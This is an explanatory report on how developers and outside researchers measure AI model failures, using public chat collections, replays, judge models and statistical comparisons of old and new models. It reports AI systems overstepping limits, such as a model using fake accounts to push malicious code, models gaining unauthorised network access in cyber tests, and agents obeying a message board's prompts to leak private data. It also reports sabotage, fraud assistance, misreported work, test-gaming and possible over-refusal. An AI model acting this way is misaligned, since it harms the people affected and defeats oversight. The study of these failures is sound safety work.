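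OpenAI has begun to test how its models respond to other agents. In one test, an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board with instructions that encouraged misbehaviour, such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so these figures don't predict how often it would happen in deployment. OpenAI has also noticed Codex agents working for the same user contacting one another, which none of its published tests measure.

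A developer could extend replay to groups of agents by having the simulator maintain one set of files and messages for all of them, so that if one agent edited a file, the others would see the change. The developer could replace one old agent with the candidate, then replace all of them, and compare the results. The developer could also plant a cheat in one agent's work and count how many others copy it.

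## Doing the work without a company's private logs

Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can replay conversations with just a set of realistic chats and a way to run the model. Anyone can pay to run most models through an API, and several collections of real chats are public. None of these collections is a random sample of ordinary users, so each reflects particular people at a particular time.

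### Who is in the public collections

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the best-known collection, *WildChat*, by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed, in two separate steps, to have their chats published. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they gathered just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. They ran the service on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, so they expect most users had some connection to the IT industry. Users didn't need an account, which may have attracted people with requests they would not make under their own names. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat as toxic, compared with 3.08% in a sample from another large collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M.

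Researchers often narrow the sample further. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) kept only English conversations, dropped those that ended in an immediate refusal or were labeled adversarial or explicit, and sampled 100,000 of the rest. These filters are reasonable for studying everyday failures, but the sample can't show how often jailbreaks succeed.

A newer release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but its later months contain huge spikes in daily conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) attributes much of this to activity that wasn't conversation, and uses only the data from before September 2024.

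LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people could try out and compare 25 models between April and August 2023. Visitors consented by accepting the terms of use, and most were hobbyists and researchers, according to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). Nearly half of the million conversations were with one small open model, Vicuna-13B, and only 7,304 were with GPT-4. The collection also includes duplicates and prompts that scripts may have submitted in bulk. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes these chats as evaluation sessions, in which users probe the models. That could be a problem for replays, because in most of the real ChatGPT conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests, people were trying out the model.

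In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the Internet Archive to find 142,808 conversations that people had made public through sharing links, up to October 2025. These users were not writing for researchers, but they chose which chats to share and probably held back the most private ones. The collection covers five services, but over 70% of the conversations are from ChatGPT and only 946 are from Claude.

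Combining collections adds variety. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, which pooled 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, covering 52 models. But a pool of unrepresentative samples may still be unrepresentative, and adjusting for topic may not help much.

Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to recognise which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, against 14% for guessing. When they matched pairs of collections by topic, purpose, type of follow-up and length, the classifier could still tell the two apart 75% to 83% of the time, only 3 to 6 percentage points less than before matching. A researcher who reweights WildChat to match ChatGPT's published mix of topics would therefore leave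 most of the differences in place. Suh and Chang didn't test whether those differences affect failure rates in replays, but they found that simulated users trained on different collections gave substantially different results for the same assistants, so it is worth repeating a study on more than one collection.

### Donated chats and public complaints

Some researchers ask people for their chat histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) paid 300 people $5 each for their ChatGPT conversations and $3 for other files, including those they had uploaded. It received about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, or roughly 460 per person. With such histories, researchers can study failures that build up over months, or that involve attachments, which OpenAI's study had to exclude. However, people willing to sell their chats for a few dollars may have less to hide than others. The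 group is also small, so a failure that affects one user in 1,000 has only about a 26% chance of affecting anyone in it.

Donated transcripts are especially valuable for studying companion apps, whose logs are otherwise closed to outsiders. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) draws on 553 donated transcripts from Replika and Character.AI, of which only 145 were long enough and not purely role-play. Donors chose what to share, so the worst conversations may be missing. The transcripts also lack the settings users wrote for their characters, so it is hard to tell whether a harmful answer came from the model or from those settings.

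Outsiders can also collect logs by working with a smaller service. *EduWild* (2026) studied, with consent, chatbots that 87 educators had built on a nonprofit platform. The cleaned dataset had 1,726 conversations, but only 900 came from the chatbots' intended users. The rest came from the chatbots' creators and other educators in the programme, and the researchers excluded these from their failure analysis because they reflected testing.

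Incident databases cover what happens after a conversation ends, which usage logs seldom do. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue launched in 2020, relies largely on news reports, so it contains lawsuits, injuries and deaths but few small failures. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) looks for harms in Reddit posts instead. A language model sorts the posts into a hierarchy of topics, and the researchers publish summaries rather than the posts. They don't present the results as representative of wider public concern.

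These sources, like the GitHub complaints about coding agents, can't show how often a failure happens. An outside team can still use the cases to write a catalogue entry, then estimate the failure's frequency by replaying public chats.

### How well WildChat predicts failures in ChatGPT

OpenAI could check whether such estimates are accurate because it has both WildChat and real ChatGPT traffic. In work published in June 2026, it had recent models write a new final answer to about 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT.

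For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that estimates from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. An error of 2.44 is surprisingly small given that the WildChat conversations are two or three years old. WildChat was less useful for comparing models. Its estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

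The companion post by Sheahan and Carroll adds two older models, so its figures differ, including those for judges that, like most outsiders, can't read the model's reasoning:

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Average error for misaligned behaviour, reasoning visible | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Average error for misaligned behaviour, reasoning hidden | 3.1 | 4.0 |

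If both publications calculated these averages the same way, the error for o3 and GPT-5 alone must have been about 5 with the reasoning visible. WildChat's accuracy therefore seems to vary considerably between models. Hiding the reasoning increased the error only modestly on average, but roughly tripled it for concealed uncertainty.

The estimates were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, with errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few very large errors probably account for most of that figure, since 95% of all estimates were within a factor of about 11. WildChat has few conversations of the kind that produce these failures. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The real rates came from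 ChatGPT rather than Codex, so the test provides no evidence about coding agents.

Even so, replaying old WildChat conversations revealed one behavior that the models in the original conversations had never shown. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in the replays at a rate similar to that in real use.

Outside researchers will probably get larger errors than OpenAI did. OpenAI ran the models with the same safeguards as in ChatGPT and scored the answers with its own judges. Someone using the API may not have the same safeguards, tools or standing instructions, and has to write new instructions for a judge. Newer models may also have been trained on WildChat, which anyone has been able to download since 2024. Williams and colleagues add that WildChat might work better for OpenAI's models than for others, because its conversations come from older versions of ChatGPT.

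### Comparing models from different developers

Developers can't share private chats with one another, so a public collection is one of the few ways to give all their models the same realistic conversations. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers. Companies disagree about what a model should refuse, so instead of using OpenAI's categories, the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer contained anything misaligned.

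Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in artificial conversations. Petri's scenarios are designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or undermining human oversight. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. The Petri results came from a published chart that left some models unlabelled, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred those models' names from the release dates.

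Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. Everyday conversations may reveal a general tendency to behave safely that carries over to high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as complying too readily or stating falsehoods with confidence, in which case neither ranking provides much information about rare and serious failures. They don't know which explanation is right.

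A sample of 10,000 answers would contain very few serious failures, so the WildChat ranking must mainly reflect common faults. Petri's ranking may do so too, and a researcher could test this by comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's scores for deception alone. Release dates might also explain part of the agreement. If newer models generally do better on both tests, the rankings will look alike even if the tests have little else in common.

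The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models, which follow policies similar to its own. Sheahan and Carroll compare this to a student "marking its own homework". The judge wasn't told which model had written each answer, but it could still have scored a familiar approach more highly. Replacing it with o3 reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may have the same bias. The agreement with Petri is more reassuring, because a strong bias would have moved OpenAI's models up relative to their places in a competitor's ranking.

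### What developers could share without releasing chats

CDT, a digital rights group in Washington, pointed out in *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) that many companies let researchers attack their models but didn't tell them how people used the models. Companies have since published more. OpenAI, for instance, regularly updates its figures on what individuals use ChatGPT for. These figures don't cover failures, but a company could publish failure rates by category in the same way. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's numbers. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the AI Observatory, told Guo that "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' usage reports.

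Developers could make their failure rates easier to check by publishing the exact instructions and version of their judge models. An outsider could then run the same measurement on WildChat and read the conversations to check the labels. The developer could also publish how far WildChat estimates were from its real rates in each category. If the WildChat estimate for the last model was 8 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 20, an outsider might multiply the next estimate by 2.5, though the gap may change from one model to the next. The main drawback of publishing a judge is that other developers could train their models to satisfy it, so a trusted evaluator should keep at least one judge private.

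A developer can also file its forecasts with a public registry before a release, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. This helps outsiders only if the company also commits to publishing the outcomes, including the embarrassing ones.

Supervised access goes further, because outsiders choose the questions. In Anthropic's 2026 programme, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR designed studies that the company ran on its own servers. The contracts let Anthropic review the work only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and information that could help people break its rules. The teams could publish unwelcome findings. Stanford's team found that in over half of the conversations it studied, users gave Claude work that affects other people or is hard to undo. This helps in deciding how much a failure like the Excel macro matters.

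The programme still left Anthropic with much of the control. It picked groups it already knew, excluded business and API customers, and made the final decision on which results to hand over. According to Anthropic's appendix, it removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, not counting one question it dropped entirely. It withheld descriptions of how people had got around its safeguards. This is sensible for security, but it means any outside catalogue of failures will be incomplete. Anthropic also found the process slow and expensive, and has not decided how far to expand it.

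The law does little to fill these gaps. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines under the European Union's Digital Services Act. This applies to a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated the service as one of these, and the research must concern systemic risks in the EU. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, but not to the public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, but it gives researchers no right to study usage data.

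## Judging whether the new model is safer

Outsiders mostly have to judge a new model by the figures its developer publishes. A developer that calls its new model safer may mean that the model handles the old model's failures better, that it fails less often in use, or that training on those failures caused the improvement. Each of these can be true without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

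| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The new model does better on old failures | New answers from both models to the same stored prompts, with the same judge | Whether the new model fails more often on other prompts |
| The new model fails less often in use | Random samples of both models' real conversations from the same weeks | Why it fails less often |
| The targeted training caused the change | Two copies of the model that differ only in whether they received that training | Whether the failures that remain are acceptable |

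A failure rate in live traffic can fall even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model is sycophantic in 10% of conversations about relationships and 1% of all others. If relationships drop from 20% of conversations to 10%, the overall rate falls from 2.8% to 1.9%, a reduction of about a third. A developer can rule this out by running an A/B test, which gives the old and new models the same mix of users in the same weeks.

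Such a trial can show that switching models reduced the failure, but it usually can't show which difference between the models was responsible, because there are many. For this reason, Anthropic made no causal claim about its training on relationship advice.

Evaluators can agree that a newer model behaves better but disagree about why. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*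 (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. Users can expect the improvement to carry over to real work only if it came from training.

The counts are also small. Nine in 43 is consistent with a true rate from about 10% to 36%, and a model that did nothing wrong in 43 runs could still have a true rate of nearly 7%.

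### When the test consists of old failures

Two equally good models might each fail at random on 5% of 10,000 prompts. The developer saves the old model's 500 failures as a test. The new model fails on only 25 of them, which looks like a 95% improvement. But it also fails on about 475 of the 9,500 prompts that the old model got right, so its total is also about 500.

The developer picked these 500 prompts because the old model had failed on them, so the old model's recorded failure rate on this test is 100%. If the old model answers the same prompts again, it fails on about 25, as the new model does, so the comparison shows no improvement.

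Real failures are rarely this random. If *pᵢ* is a model's chance of failing on prompt *i*, the share of its saved failures that it will fail again is, on average,

Σ*pᵢ*² / Σ*pᵢ*.

The result is 5% when every prompt has a 5% chance of failure, and it approaches 100% when a small group of hard prompts causes most of the failures. The table compares four invented cases. In the last three, a model always fails on certain prompts, and the rest of its failures are about 100 random ones.

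| Situation | Old model, rerun on its 500 failures | New model, same 500 prompts | New model, all 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures are random, and the models are equally good | 25 | 25 | 500 |
| The same 400 prompts always defeat both models | 401 | 401 | 500 |
| 400 prompts always defeat the old model, and the new one now gets 200 of them right | 401 | 201 | 300 |
| Each model has its own 400 prompts that always defeat it | 401 | 9 | 500 |

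If both models fail on the same hard prompts, a developer that skips the rerun will report a 20% improvement where there is none. If the new model handles half of the hard prompts, the developer could report a 60% improvement without the rerun (from 500 to 201) or 50% with it (from 401 to 201). The improvement across all 10,000 prompts is 40%, the figure that describes ordinary use if the prompts are a random sample of traffic.

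A rerun doesn't help when the two models have different weaknesses. The new model then fails on 9 of the saved prompts and the old one on 401, an improvement of 98%. The new model has stopped making the old mistakes, but it makes just as many new ones, which the test doesn't contain. If the developer had saved the new model's failures instead, the old model would have looked 98% better. Anthropic's test of relationship advice used conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, so it may overstate the improvement too. A developer can avoid the problem by also testing both models on a random sample, or on failures collected from both.

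### Reading the GPT-5 addendum

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is good practice for reading such results. It compares the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with the October version, which OpenAI had trained to respond better to people in distress. The scores come from the tests that OpenAI built around earlier failures, and 1 is a perfect score. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts or any margins of error.

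It is still possible to work out how large a test would have to be for each change to exceed noise. If the old score is *a* and the new score is *b*, the difference is significant at the usual 95% level when the number of prompts is at least about

3.84 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)².

The formula is unreliable for very small tests, so the figures for the two largest changes come from an exact calculation.

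| Category | August | October | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | about 10 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | about 10 |
| Exploitative sexual content | 0.785 | 0.910 | about 60 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | about 140 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 | about 600 |
| Threatening hate | 0.780 | 0.791 | about 10,700 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 | about 7,900 |

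Unsafe answers fell from 72.7% with the August model to 7.4% with the October model in the mental health test, and from 49.3% to 2.4% in the emotional reliance test. Drops this large would exceed noise in almost any test. Prompts that the August model had failed by chance are also a poor explanation, because these two tests did not exist when that model launched and OpenAI ran them on it later. If its earlier failures had been random, far more than 27.3% of its answers in the mental health test would have been safe. But the October model may have weaknesses of its own that a test based on earlier models' failures would miss.

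The small decline for extremism and the small rise for threatening hate are probably noise, unless the tests were very large. But ten of the eleven older categories improved. If nothing had really changed and the categories were independent, ten or more would improve only about 0.6% of the time. Some general improvement is therefore likely, even though many of the individual changes are impossible to assess.

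A model that had simply become more cautious would produce the same pattern. The judge checked only that answers contained nothing disallowed, so a model that refused every request would score 1 in every category. More refusals could also explain why all four jailbreak scores in the addendum rose. The addendum does not test whether the October model refused requests it should have answered.

It does test factual accuracy with SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short questions. The rate of hallucination, meaning confidently false answers, rose from 0.49 to 0.52. This increase is small beside the mental health result but probably real, because with 4,000 questions its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 5 percentage points. However, OpenAI rounded the scores to two decimals, and a true increase of only 2 points would be within the noise. The fall in accuracy from 0.46 to 0.44 is just within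 the noise. In a separate test with images, OpenAI reports that the score for attack planning fell from 1.000 to 0.995, a drop that a single bad answer in a test of 200 could cause.

The addendum is strong evidence that the October model handled two kinds of old failure better. Evidence about actual use has to come from OpenAI's separate estimates for live traffic. Neither source isolates the effect of the training.

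### A procedure for checking a new model

A developer can prevent most of these mistakes by planning the comparison before it trains the model:

1. Set aside some of the conversations behind each catalogue entry and keep them out of training. Put all of one user's conversations, and all versions of one scenario, on the same side of the split. Otherwise the test will contain near-copies of the training examples.
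2. Have both models answer the held-out failures several times, along with a random sample of recent traffic.
3. Label the answers with a judge that played no part in training and doesn't know which model wrote them. People should read some of the answers too, starting with those on which this judge disagrees with the one used in training.
4. Compare the numbers of failures as well as the percentages, and decide in advance how big a difference would matter.
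5. Test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to find out whether the model now refuses too much, and search its answers for failures that the catalogue doesn't contain.
6. Release the model to a small random group of users first, with written conditions for withdrawing it.
7. Where the budget allows, train a second copy without the targeted examples. Researchers call this an ablation.

How much the fourth step can show depends on the number of failures. Suppose each model gives the same number of answers, and the old one fails 40 times and the new one 20 times. If the models were equally good, each of the 60 failures would be equally likely to come from either, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time. That is decent evidence of an improvement, although the true reduction could be anything from about 14% to 71%. If the old model failed 4 times and the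 new one twice, the percentage reduction would be the same, but equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 69% of the time.

If a failure occurs 20 times in 100,000 answers, a team needs about 200,000 answers from the old model to expect 40 cases. The same number of answers gives stronger evidence if both models answer the same prompts, because the team can then ignore the prompts on which both fail. Suppose the old model fails on 40 prompts and the new model on 20, with 15 prompts in common. That leaves 25 prompts on which only the old model fails and 5 on which only the new one does. Equally good models would produce a gap at least that large only about 0.03% of the time.

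Searching for new failures matters because a developer may have already trained against the known ones. A year after researchers first reported blackmail in staged tests, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more failures in advanced models working as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. A developer that only repeated the blackmail test would have found none of these.

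A staged release protects users only from failures that someone measures during it, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed. To detect that a failure has doubled from 20 to 40 per 100,000 answers, a team has to label roughly 100,000 answers from each model, which is feasible for a large service. A trial of a week or two would still miss failures that develop slowly, such as emotional reliance, whatever the sample size.

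Ablations are expensive because they require a second training run. A developer could use a smaller model or repeat only the last stage of training, but the result may not hold for the full-sized model. Training is also partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so two copies trained on identical data will differ a little. The developer needs to know how large these differences usually are before attributing a small improvement to the targeted examples.

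### How far METR could confirm Anthropic's claims

Some safety claims are too broad to judge by comparing failure counts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

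The rating depends on several linked claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. It also expects its safeguards to prevent much of the harm that misalignment might cause. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger.

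In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

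Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They could check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence Anthropic described, but not whether that evidence was complete. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. Examples in the internal version that were left out of the public one led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

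METR had much more access when it studied how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Greater access let METR question a specific claim, but the public can check only part of its reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers advance faster.

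In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks verification is the wrong goal for now because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. She would prefer outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. The contrast with OpenAI's forecasts supports her complaint, since a forecast of 25 failures per 100,000 answers can turn out to be wrong, but it is hard to say what, short of a disaster, would refute a rating of "low".

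### Why few observed failures are weak evidence

A company may have seen few serious failures because it searched in the wrong places. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR.

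Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. They contained no further incidents as serious as the four. This search provides much better evidence than the original one, but only about incidents that leave signs of internet access.

Even a complete search can provide little evidence about the rarest dangers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and that the flaw appears only in a situation that arises once in ten million runs. A model with the flaw would have about a 90% chance of completing a million runs without incident, and a model without it would certainly do so. A million clean runs would therefore lower the probability of the flaw only from 10% to about 9.1%.

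A clean record also depends on both how often a model tries to do something harmful and how likely it is to succeed, and these may change separately. If a model makes one attempt in a million runs and one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a catastrophe would be expected once in a billion runs. If its successor makes attempts just as rarely but succeeds one time in ten, the risk is a hundred times higher, although the number of attempts in the logs hasn't changed. METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic therefore matters. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, their good record is weak evidence that a more capable successor will be safe.
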